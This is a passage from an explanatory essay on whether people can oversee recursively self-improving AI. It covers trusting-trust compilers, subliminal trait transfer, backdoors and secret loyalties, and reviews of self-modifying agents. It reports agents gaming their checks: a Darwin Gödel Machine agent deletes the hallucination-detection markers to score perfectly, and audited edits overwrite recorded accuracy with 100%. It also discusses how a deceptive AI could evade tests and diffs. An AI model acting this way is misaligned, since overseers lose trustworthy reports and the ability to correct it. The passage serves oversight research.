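A design that nobody has explained may become explicable once somebody makes the effort. The most direct test of this used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in its internal activity that might correspond to chess concepts unknown to people. They kept only concepts that were teachable, meaning that a weaker version of the network could learn them from example positions, and new, meaning that they fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

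Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. Even some of the best players in the world could learn from concepts found inside a network.

Four players are too few to show how large the effect is. Because the concepts were filtered for teachability, the result applies only to those that at least one other learner had already acquired, and what an inspector worries about might be among the rest. The grandmasters also learned from example moves, not from a statement of the idea, and a player can get better at finding a move without being able to say why it is good. That is fine for winning games, but an inspector usually has to tell someone else what is wrong.

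In one case from mathematics, people did produce the explanation. The Jacobian conjecture held that a map built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind whenever a certain quantity, its Jacobian determinant, is a constant other than zero. By July 2026, people working with the AI model Fable had a counterexample in three dimensions. Checking it only requires calculating the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this check is extremely quick, and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example. He then wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* to make sense of it.

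It is encouraging that a correct result nobody would have guessed was quickly checked and then explained in a way other people could follow, though some machine-checked proofs still lack such an explanation. But one of the world's leading mathematicians spent time on this single short formula because it settled a famous problem. A new generation of AI may contain thousands of unexplained choices, none of them famous. People can probably understand the ones they choose to study, but they would have to know which ones to choose.

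### Whether people can understand anything in the end

Some people think such digestion will always be possible because human intelligence is universal, meaning that people can eventually understand anything, even if slowly. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts this. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can grasp intuitively. Physicists can predict the outcome of any quantum experiment, but they may lack the intuition to see everything the theory makes possible. Conitzer compares them to an alien with a poor feel for ordinary mechanics, who could predict the outcome of any experiment with moving bodies but might never think of the wheel.

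Conitzer's larger argument is that people who discuss recursive self-improvement have different outcomes in mind, even when it takes off. There are three levels:

- The AI is a supercharged version of today's. It breaks into computer systems and proves theorems far more easily, but acts on the physical world only through interfaces that already exist.
- The AI acts in the physical world directly, for instance by running robot factories or sending out space probes. It still reasons in terms that people can understand.
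- The AI conceives of the world in a fundamentally different way. People watch things change and cannot follow what is happening, even if the AI wants their opinion.

At the third level, asking people for feedback is like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can give useful feedback on whether to have dinner before the walk, but not on the move. Conitzer does not predict that the third level will come about. He complains that hardly anyone seems to have thought hard about which level to expect, and he is not sure how one would argue that the second is likely and the third is not.

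The wheel example is less discouraging for an inspector than for an inventor, because an inspector is given the design. The alien could not think of the wheel, but if somebody handed it one, it could work out that wheels roll. The inspector's difficulty is knowing which predictions to ask for. An alien that had never imagined transport might test whether the wheel is poisonous, find that it is not, and approve it.

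Others hope that structure, rather than the power of the human mind, will make designs understandable. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, calls the inside of today's networks totally incomprehensible and contrasts them with nearly everything else engineers have built. Nobody should expect to understand at a glance a system that has learned from vast amounts of data, but Erden argues that it is reasonable to ask for a design whose upper levels make sense and whose individual levels make sense when examined separately. Large human projects already work this way. No single person understands every part of an airliner, but each part has a specialist who understands it, and somebody has written down how the parts interact.

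If Erden is right, understanding a design depends mostly on whether it can be divided into parts that people can study separately, and a very clever design could still be divided this way. An airliner with millions of parts can be, but Thompson's circuit of 32 cells could not. Such a structure would let people follow designs through Conitzer's first two levels, though the shortage of reading time would still limit them. It might not be enough at the third level, where even a single well-separated part could depend on an idea that no specialist has. Today's networks give little evidence about whether designs already depend on such ideas, because people's failure to understand most of the weights may only mean that nobody has untangled them yet.

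People can also stop understanding before they reach any limit. Conitzer gives the example of a judge who decides on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple tool in a familiar setting, overseers are even less likely to contradict a superhuman AI that argues for the safety of its successor. (Whether they should believe its reasoning, even when it writes the reasoning out, is a further problem.)

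### Requiring designs that people can read

If selecting designs by their results doesn't favour readable ones, overseers can refuse to run any successor whose design people cannot follow.

One proposal is to put code into a canonical form, which permits only one way to write each thing. Programmers make many choices that don't affect what a program does, such as the names of variables and the order of independent steps. A program with 1,000 two-way choices like these has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equivalent versions, and an AI with bad intentions could search among them for the rare one that triggers an obscure fault in a compiler. If a tool first rewrites everything into the canonical form, the AI no longer controls those choices. Comparing generations also becomes easier, because the tool removes differences that are only stylistic, so the AI can't obscure a change merely by rewording the code.

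In practice, a canonical form standardizes a program's style but not its method. An ideal form would turn any two programs with the same behaviour into the same text, but no procedure can do this for programs in general, because it would amount to deciding whether any two programs are equivalent, which computer scientists have proved impossible. A full table of inputs and outputs can serve as the ideal form for a small function with yes-or-no inputs, but the table doubles in length with each extra input and has more than a billion rows at 30 inputs.

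Requiring code to follow a canonical form makes it uniform but doesn't make the program's purpose clear. The permitted way of writing something will sometimes be slower than the best way, though this drawback seems modest compared with the benefits. But the choices that remain may be the ones that matter. Suppose an AI has to choose between two respectable databases, one of which comes with a default password that careless users never change. Either choice is easy to defend, and the AI can write an honest list of the advantages of the one with the password. The choice is between only two options and is in plain view, yet no rule about style would affect it.

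Making neural networks explainable takes a stronger measure. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI with most of the weights forced to be zero. A zero weight is the same as no connection, so each neuron was linked to only a few others. The researchers then gave the models simple Python programming tasks and, for each one, removed every part of the network that it did not need, leaving the circuit for that task.

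One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later step copies the opening mark's type to the end of the quoted text. A patient reader can follow every step of the circuit. The researchers checked that the circuit could do the task by itself and that the model failed at the task without it. On average, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those found in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

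Gao and colleagues changed Thompson's approach in one way, by restricting the connections instead of letting cells interact freely. Training still selected only by results, but it produced parts that people can name rather than a tangle like Thompson's. Their work also addresses part of Erden's complaint that researchers mostly try to explain networks after training instead of building them to be understandable.

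The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits clearer but weakened performance. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A network with hundreds of billions of weights is about 10,000 times as large. The tasks, such as matching quotation marks, were also much simpler than planning or deceiving.

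No company is likely to pay a hundred times as much for its main product while its rivals do not. It might pay that much for a small component with one important job, such as deciding when to halt a training run. Gao and colleagues also have early results from using a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one, which would avoid rebuilding the large model as a sparse one.

Overseers could check a limit on connections as easily in the fiftieth generation of a redesigned AI as in the first, because a computer can count the zeros among the weights quickly and the count doesn't require trusting the AI that produced them. But a network with few connections can still be hard to understand. One neuron may do several unrelated jobs, and an AI that designs successors to pass the count has no reason to avoid this. Overseers would be wise to also test whether people who have studied the circuit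 can predict what the network will get wrong when a part is removed.

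## Hidden properties that pass from version to version

People could understand every part of a design and still be wrong about what the system will do, because a person or machine has to build the system from that design. If an earlier version of the AI built it, that version may have added a property that the design doesn't mention.

### What a compiler can pass on

The classic statement of the problem is a lecture about compilers, which gwern cited against Kruel. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code, which a computer can run. A compiler has source code of its own, and usually the previous version of the compiler translates it. Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, pointed out that the previous version can therefore pass on something that no longer appears in any source code. (This Thompson co-created Unix and is not the Thompson of the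 evolved circuit.)

Thompson's lecture gives a harmless example, the number that stands for a special character. A programmer has to state this number once in the compiler's source code. The programmer can then delete it, and every later version of the compiler will still handle the character correctly, because each version gets the number from the one that built it. Thompson showed that a malicious property can persist in the same way, and concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

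A corrupted compiler and a clean one can have identical source code, so reading the source does not reveal these flaws. Reading the machine code is slow and requires software tools. According to Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), the victim of Thompson's demonstration disassembled the machine code and still noticed nothing, because the compiler had corrupted the disassembler too. Yudkowsky warns of the same risk with analysis tools that the AI could have altered.

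### A correction that nobody could trust

*Is a Self-Iterating AGI Vulnerable to Thompson-style Trojans?*, an essay also posted on a forum, applies Thompson's lecture to an AI that builds its own next version. Training data and architecture take the place of source code, and the trained model takes the place of machine code. Suppose overseers ask the AI which futures it values, and it answers that it likes the ones with lots of suffering. They tell it to fix this in the next version. The AI can change the training to give the next version better values, or to make it give a better answer while keeping the old values and ensuring that later versions do the same. The overseers get a satisfactory answer either way. The forum version concludes that once such an AI has shown bad values, people can never fully trust any correction, even if they verify every training input themselves and test the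 result thoroughly.

An old compiler translates the new compiler's code, but a separate training program, rather than the old AI model, turns data into the new model's weights. That program is ordinary software that repeats a fairly simple calculation. If people checked every input, ran a training program that the AI had never touched, and started from fresh random numbers, the old AI could influence the new one only through something in the inputs that the check had missed.

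Hidden properties can pass to a new version in two ways. Developers usually correct a model by adjusting its existing weights, which nobody can read, so whatever is hidden in them may carry over. The old model may also have written some of the training data, which may carry more than people can see in it. The essay's conclusion is therefore most plausible when overseers retrain the suspect model on its own output, and much less plausible when they train a new model from scratch on data from elsewhere.

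Heavy redesign also makes a hidden property harder to pass on. A planted piece of code has to recognise the program it is meant to alter, and it stops working if that program changes too much. An attacker can plant several pieces that recognise different parts of the program, but a fixed mechanism would probably not survive many generations of an AI that rewrites most of itself. An AI that intends to pass a property on is harder to stop, because it can study its successor and adapt.

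The words "never fully trust" also set too high a standard, since overseers need a check that makes a flaw less likely, not certainty. Such a check was found for compilers, after about twenty years in which people thought none existed. Schneier summed up that earlier belief as "everyone knows that there's no defense."

### Compiling twice

Henry Spencer sketched the defence in a very short posting in 1998. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tried it on real compilers. It requires a second compiler that has nothing to do with the suspect one. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled its own source code, the procedure is as follows:

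1. Use the suspect compiler to compile its own source code, and check that the result is identical to the suspect compiler. A corrupted compiler can pass this test. Its purpose is to confirm that the testers have all the right files and settings.
2. Use the second compiler to compile the same source code. Call the result stage 1.
3. Use stage 1 to compile the source code again. Call the result stage 2.
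4. Compare stage 2 with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

Stage 1 won't match the suspect compiler, because two compilers rarely translate a long program in the same way. But if nothing has been added to the suspect compiler, both are translations of the same source code, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Stage 2 must then match the suspect compiler exactly. If the suspect compiler does contain something extra, the comparison will fail, because stage 2 comes only from the source code and the second compiler and won't have the addition.

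A match proves that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, which makes the source worth reading. Someone still has to read it, because the source itself could be harmful. A mismatch proves only that one of the assumptions is false, and the reason may be innocent. Wheeler's trials exposed a deliberately corrupted compiler and also found an ordinary bug in a compiler that was mistranslating itself. The method also worked on GCC, a very widely used compiler.

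The second compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as it does nothing malicious during this job. It must be able to compile the language that the suspect compiler's source is written in. That source must describe a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. The testers must also trust the machines and the comparison program. Wheeler found that the first step often fails in practice, because organisations don't record everything they would need to rebuild their own software.

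Using the second compiler to check the suspect one is safer than switching to the second one entirely, because an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers instead of just one. Testers can also repeat the procedure with a third and a fourth compiler. Switching may be impractical anyway, since the second compiler may be too slow for daily use.

### What an AI would need for the same check

For an AI, the nearest equivalent would need training that anyone can repeat exactly, an independently built trainer, and an older model that people have reason to trust.

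Training can be made repeatable, but this is harder than it sounds. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. Different hardware adds in different orders, so the same training procedure produces different weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small language model whose developers fixed the order of every operation. They published the data, the code and a copy of the weights from every hundredth step, and anyone with an ordinary computer can rerun any step and get the same bits. Fixing the order makes the core calculations run several times slower than usual.

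Others have done this for parts of the process with larger models. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replays of all 2,100 steps it tested from the fine-tuning (further training) of models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Its auditor also rejected forged training records and accepted honest ones. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) cites an October 2026 post from the chip maker NVIDIA on exactly repeatable training at scale, and *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) describes deterministic software behind a leading Chinese model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability "a *tractable engineering problem* rather than a fundamental limit". It cites a slowdown of about 60% for running a finished model repeatably in a first version, and about 34% in a later one.

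A replay corresponds to step 1 of Wheeler's procedure. It can show that a set of weights came from the recorded data and code, which rules out a swapped file or a secret edit. But if the training software is corrupted, the replay will reproduce the corruption.

An independently built trainer would deal with that, but the systems described above don't supply one. *OPEN-1B* relies on a single proprietary library for every type of hardware, and a fault in that library would appear identically on every type. A second trainer would also have to agree with the first more closely than Wheeler's compilers do. Two compilers may translate differently because compiling a second time cancels the difference, but training has no equivalent step. If two trainers round numbers differently, they produce networks that behave slightly differently, and what those networks write for the next generation will differ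 too. Programmers could write a second trainer that adds numbers in the same order as the first, and it seems reasonable for a laboratory to pay for one. Wheeler's method already works on the compilers that turn the training software into machine code.

Older models also exist, including some from before 2025, when AI wrote little of the laboratories' code. Overseers could have one of these models write a fresh version of the training data that the suspect model wrote, train a second successor on it, and compare the two successors. But the successors would differ for innocent reasons, so they would never match exactly, and the comparison could reveal only a large difference. The older model also has to be capable of the work. Wheeler's second compiler has to compile only one program and can do it slowly, but a model from 2024 can't do the research of a model from 2026 at any speed. Models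 that learned from much the same web pages are also not very independent. Wheeler discusses an experiment in which separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. That result matters little for compiling twice, because two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-perpetuating corruption by accident, but two language models could easily acquire the same bad habit.

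### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The idea that clean-looking data might carry something hidden was speculative until 2025, when Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student often names the teacher's favourite, even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

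When Nief and colleagues repeated this with an open model called Qwen, a student of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, against 8.9% for the original model. But the researchers had trained these students with a standing instruction that identified them as Qwen, and when the test left the instruction out, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect also depended on the settings of LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on to the weights, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

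Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passed between copies of one model but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. They also proved a result that helps explain this, for a teacher made by slightly changing a model's weights. If a student starts from the model's original weights and takes a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, the step cannot take it further from the teacher. The guarantee does not cover students that start from different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested two unrelated models in both directions and found no transfer. For example, students of a Qwen teacher that preferred cats named the cat 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before training.

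A shared starting model now seems to help transfer a great deal, but it doesn't seem necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. When student and teacher had the same starting model, 97% of students met this criterion, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% met it, and their typical gain was under one point, though the largest was 61 points. The researchers also saw transfer when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, which suggests that LoRA isn't essential.

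The protection was weaker when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a common way to train one model from another. Transfer was not consistently stronger between same-model pairs. However, much of the signal in those trials was hardly hidden, because the teacher gave animal names a higher probability. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the calculation, transfer fell sharply.

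*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits more complicated than a fondness for wolves, always with a teacher and student that started from the same model. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. Another teacher cheated at computer chess, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A student can therefore inherit a behaviour together with the condition that triggers it, though in each case the student's version was weaker than the teacher's.

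All of that covers a single step from teacher to student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations in three separate lines of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen trained only on numbers that the previous generation produced. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The next generation mentioned them in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The unmodified model never mentioned them in 300 tries.

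When the researchers removed the standing instruction from the test, the tenth generation mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. An inspector who ran only that test would have passed the model, but a measurement of its internal activity still detected the trait on every prompt. The researchers also took the difference in activity between a tenth-generation model and the original, and added it to the original's activity. The original then began to mention owls in about 19% of answers under the same conditions.

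An inspector could not simply have used that measurement, because the researchers built it from teachers they knew loved owls. The lines were also not typical, as the researchers chose two of the three for the unusually large share of the teacher's answers that survived the filter. In a real lineage, each generation would also train on much other material, which might or might not dilute a trait.

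### Inheritance by accident and by design

In these experiments, people gave the first teacher its trait and no model tried to pass it on, so the results are evidence about accidental inheritance. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in ChatGPT, whose use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and kept rising in later versions. The company traced this to a reward that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality but also favoured metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The habit then spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI found many uses of the word in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5, which was already in training by the time the company understood the cause.

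Anyone could search for the word "goblin", but investigators could not have found the cause by inspecting only the newest version, because it was a reward for a personality that GPT-5.5 never launched with. They needed the old rewards and training data, which Yudkowsky's flight recorder was meant to provide. Where such records are missing, inspectors can sometimes recover part of a model's ancestry from the models themselves. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested twelve descendants of models trained on output from DeepSeek-R1 and found R1's signature in all of them.

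The evidence for deliberate hiding consists of a scenario, some planted examples and a few theorems. In the scenario, from Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), an attacker gives a model a secret loyalty. The model later does nearly all of a company's AI research and tampers with development so that every successor has the same loyalty. The attacker could be a foreign power, an employee or a misaligned AI. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* states that people can already train open models to have secret loyalties that tests of behaviour alone don't detect. Nobody has reported a model planting a secret loyalty in its successor of its own accord.

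An accidental trait doesn't change in response to inspection, so a test that would have caught it last year will probably catch it this year. But an AI that hides something on purpose can learn what the tests are and choose a version that passes them. A high catch rate for accidental traits is therefore weak evidence that the tests will catch deceit.

Forethought's main remedy is a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into a model, together with audits and safeguards against anyone swapping the finished model for another. With all three in place, it expects defenders to have a strong advantage. In January 2026, it suspected that the leading companies had only the audits.

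### Finding a hidden behaviour, or removing it unfound

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain hidden behaviours that no efficient inspection can find, even with full access to the model. This rules out an efficient inspection method that always works. The proof does not establish how often inspectors will encounter such behaviours, or whether they need to find them.

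Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, identifies a large class of cases where defenders inspecting a model can do well. In these cases, the model misbehaves only when its input meets a secret condition, which it learned purely from examples labelled as meeting the condition or not. Training cannot instil a condition that is too hard to learn, and defenders with as many labelled examples as the attacker had can learn any condition it does instil by running the same training procedure. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no hidden condition that both worked for the attacker and defeated the defenders.

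The defenders need those examples, and they may have none until something has gone wrong. The theorem also doesn't apply if someone writes the behaviour directly into the weights, plants it through the random numbers used in training, or crafts the training inputs around the secret. Overseers of a self-modifying AI can guard against the first two by forbidding direct edits to the weights and picking the random numbers themselves after the AI has handed over its data and code. They can then replay the training exactly to confirm that it alone produced the weights. Crafted inputs are harder to prevent, because the AI may be the one supplying them.

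People can remove a behaviour without finding it, just as they wash germs off their hands without seeing them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a program that does arithmetic and gets a random 15% of sums wrong. Suppose the program keeps only the last two digits of each answer, and someone wants 20 + 30. They pick a random number, say 57, and ask for 20 + 57, which is 77. They then ask for 30 − 57, which is 73, and finally for 77 + 73, which is 50. Each answer is wrong 15% of the time, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and nobody has to know which sums the program gets wrong.

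The paper proves that related methods work against deliberate tampering when a task's right answers nearly follow certain kinds of rule, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a short decision tree. The defender tests the model on random inputs that look like everyday ones, so a fault planted at a few chosen inputs rarely affects the results. The guarantee depends on the task and requires no assumptions about the suspect model. Nobody knows of such a rule for "write the next version of this AI", so the method can't remove faults from a whole successor, though it might work for a small component that does a simple numerical task.

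Subliminal traits may be easier to remove. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. But shuffling isn't reliable. Tang and colleagues found that the frequencies of the numbers alone, without their order, preserved 40 to 92% of the effect in one family of small models and 5 to 36% in another. Using data from a teacher with a different starting model from the student's should help more, at least when the student is trained only on the teacher's text and not its probabilities.

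Inspectors can also look for the trait in the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies inherited traits without access to the training data, by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions that correspond to words in the original model. Subtracting old weights from new ones can therefore reveal an inherited trait, provided that the successor is an edited copy and a word can name the trait.

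## Checking each change instead of the whole design

Most changes to a system are much smaller than the system itself, so people may be able to check each change instead of inspecting an unfamiliar design from scratch. If they understood version one and have checked every change since, they should still understand version one hundred. Similarly, a bank customer who knows the opening balance and checks each transaction as it comes in can be sure of the balance after a thousand of them.

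For neural networks, nobody fully understood the first version, so overseers can't reach a full understanding of later versions by tracking the changes. They can still use the changes to judge safety. If the first version proved safe in long use and every later change is harmless, the hundredth version should be about as safe, even if nobody understands large parts of it.

A forum comment from 2012 gives the strongest argument for watching an AI this way from the start. An AI has to decide to hide its thoughts while they are still visible, so an overseer who has watched every step will see that decision. The AI can't conceal the decision afterward either, because the overseer would also see it decide to do that. The commenter added that even an AI that rewrites its own code can do nothing that its original program did not entail.

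The argument is sound but incomplete, and it has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's flight recorder. The plan must be visible at some point, but the overseer still has to recognise it. Someone in the thread replied that the hard part is predicting everything the original program entails. The first decision to hide something may also seem minor, just as people who end up lying about a project often start by putting off bad news for a week.

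### Flaws that nobody decided on

Some flaws don't involve a decision. jacobt's *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, a forum post from the same period, describes a program that solves optimisation problems and rewrites itself. A fixed scorer accepts a rewrite only if it does better on a set of sample problems, after a penalty for length. Every rewrite must improve the score immediately, so the scorer would reject a plot to give up performance now for power later.

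A commenter objected that this kind of selection yields "whatever works", and that humans, who came from a similar process, care about things like souls in heaven. jacobt conceded that "goal drift" might occur, in which a program acquires goals other than solving the problems but still solves them well. The scorer would keep such a program because of its results. An overseer watching for the first decision to deceive would miss the drift, because no version would have made such a decision.

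The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from an experiment by Roesner and Kohno. They gave Hyperagents, the system that can revise its own rules for improvement, benchmark tasks with self-signed security certificates, which normally trigger a warning. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless, unrelated tasks. More rounds on a clean benchmark did not remove the fault, but a benchmark that explicitly penalised it did.

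Someone reading each change could have caught this one, since the instruction was in plain words. So checking changes can work even where the argument about the first decision doesn't apply, provided that the changes are readable and the reader knows what to worry about. (Some inherited properties appear in no record of changes, as the previous section explained.)

### An agent that edits its own code

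The best-known attempt to build such a system is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Its namesake, the Gödel machine, is a theoretical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin version tries the change out instead. It starts as a simple coding agent, consisting of a language model that never changes and some Python code that does. At first it has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round goes as follows:

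1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a feature that might help.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
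5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The last rule matters because a change that lowers an agent's score sometimes leads to a better agent later. Two ancestors of the final best agent scored lower than their own parents.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks the agent solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot. Much of the gain remained when the researchers swapped in a different language model, so that part came from the Python code, which people can read. One important change replaced a tool that could only overwrite whole files. The new tool replaces one exact piece of text, and makes no edit if the text is missing or appears more than once. Any programmer could follow this change, and the agent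 wrote 65 lines of tests to go with it.

This is close to the best case for checking changes. The edits are short and written in an ordinary programming language. The agent cannot modify the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so it cannot alter the lineage.

### The agent with the perfect score

In another run, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its language model. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result without using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, though it had run none.

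To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own writing, the model was imitating a tool. They hid the checking code from the agent because they had found that agents cheated more often when they could see it.

One agent, number 96 in the archive, made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Number 114 scored a perfect 2 by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the check found nothing because the model had no markers to copy.

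The lineage made the cause easy to find. Number 114 was only two changes from the starting agent, so a reviewer had two edits to read, and the researchers could identify and publish the one responsible. A reviewer with only the finished agent would have had a much harder time, because its code records tool use in a tidy format and nothing in it suggests that something is missing. Comparing two versions reveals a deletion, but there may be no sign of it in the later version alone.

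Even with the comparison, a hurried reviewer might have approved the edit. It is a few dozen lines long, and its comment, "Use structured format instead of text markers", sounds like routine tidying. To see the harm, the reviewer had to know that a hidden check elsewhere relied on those markers. Judging a change therefore requires some understanding of the system around it, and people may lose that understanding as the system goes through more generations.

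### What a later audit found in the records

Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. The following year, *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used an AI auditor to check the published records of the Darwin Gödel Machine and four other systems. The auditor looked for edits that corrupt the improvement process, such as those that make a version look better than it is. In one example, two lines in a mostly harmless change overwrite the recorded accuracy with 100%.

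They first tested several auditors by planting bad edits in real changes, each matched with a harmless edit in the same place. The auditor that located the most bad edits found 87% of them and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. For the real records they used a much cheaper model, which had found 75% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones in the test. It reported at least one problem in 63% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 74% of Hyperagents' rounds.

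Those rates are probably too high. A round can contain many edits, and people checked only a sample of the auditor's findings. If the auditor wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary edits, it would raise at least one false alarm in nearly half of harmless ten-edit rounds. Ordinary edits may be easier to clear than the planted ones, though, which had the same apparent purpose as the bad edits. The categories also ignore intent, so a careless mistake counts as tampering. The two papers may therefore disagree less than they appear to.

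The problems' persistence is more worrying than their number. In both systems, some problems that entered in the first ten rounds were still in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. The final best agents averaged 3.5 apparent problems in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in Hyperagents. Selecting for high scores had not removed these problems, and some of them may have raised the scores.

Wang and colleagues could trace this only because the records linked each agent to its parent. They could not reconstruct the lineage for another system, ADAS, from its published files, so they could count problems but not trace them from one agent to the next.

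Whether such records are kept depends partly on who requires them. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that without tamper-proof logs, each self-modification overwrites the trail from an output back to a decision and a responsible person. It treats missing logs as a design choice, made because monitoring is expensive or slows the system down, and argues that company directors who accept this choice could be liable under Delaware law for breaching their duty of oversight. No court has yet applied that duty to self-improving AI.

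### Successors that change more of themselves

Newer systems let the agent change more of itself, as Hyperagents does, or leave less time for review. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how promising its whole branch of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools in the middle of a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine pauses between versions, so a person could read each change then, but an agent that edits itself while working has no such pause unless someone adds one.

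In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the AI evaluators that score the agents change as well, so a rising score might only reflect a more lenient evaluator. The system therefore keeps each evaluator fixed between checkpoints. At a checkpoint, a new evaluator can replace the old one only after a comparison on a fixed set of examples with objective or human labels. The system then rescores earlier agents as needed, so old and new scores remain comparable.

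The fixed examples matter. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the papers that Pu and colleagues review, tested what happens when evaluation criteria and an agent's skills evolve together. Without fixed reference points, a measure of report quality ended up passing almost everything, even though a separate score for the skills improved. Overseers who check changes need at least one fixed reference point that the AI cannot edit.

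### Comparing the insides of two networks

All of these records are of changes to text. In model diffing, researchers try to compare two versions of a network in a similarly readable way. They give both versions the same input, record the internal activity at the same place in each, and try to interpret the difference. If the successor is an edited copy, the places still correspond, and the difference leaves out much of what the two versions share.

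Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that comparing a model before and after further training can reveal the subject of that training. They studied models trained further on a narrow subject, such as documents asserting a false fact. They gave the original and altered models random, unrelated text and measured the difference in activity over the first few words. Adding this difference to a model's activity as it wrote made it produce text similar to the training material. An AI investigator with access to the differences identified the subject much better than investigators that could only question the model.

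An overseer would want this because nobody has to guess the subject beforehand. But the trace seems to come from training too heavily on narrow data. When the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, the trace largely disappeared. Most real updates use broad material, and an AI that wanted to conceal a narrow change could add ordinary text on purpose.

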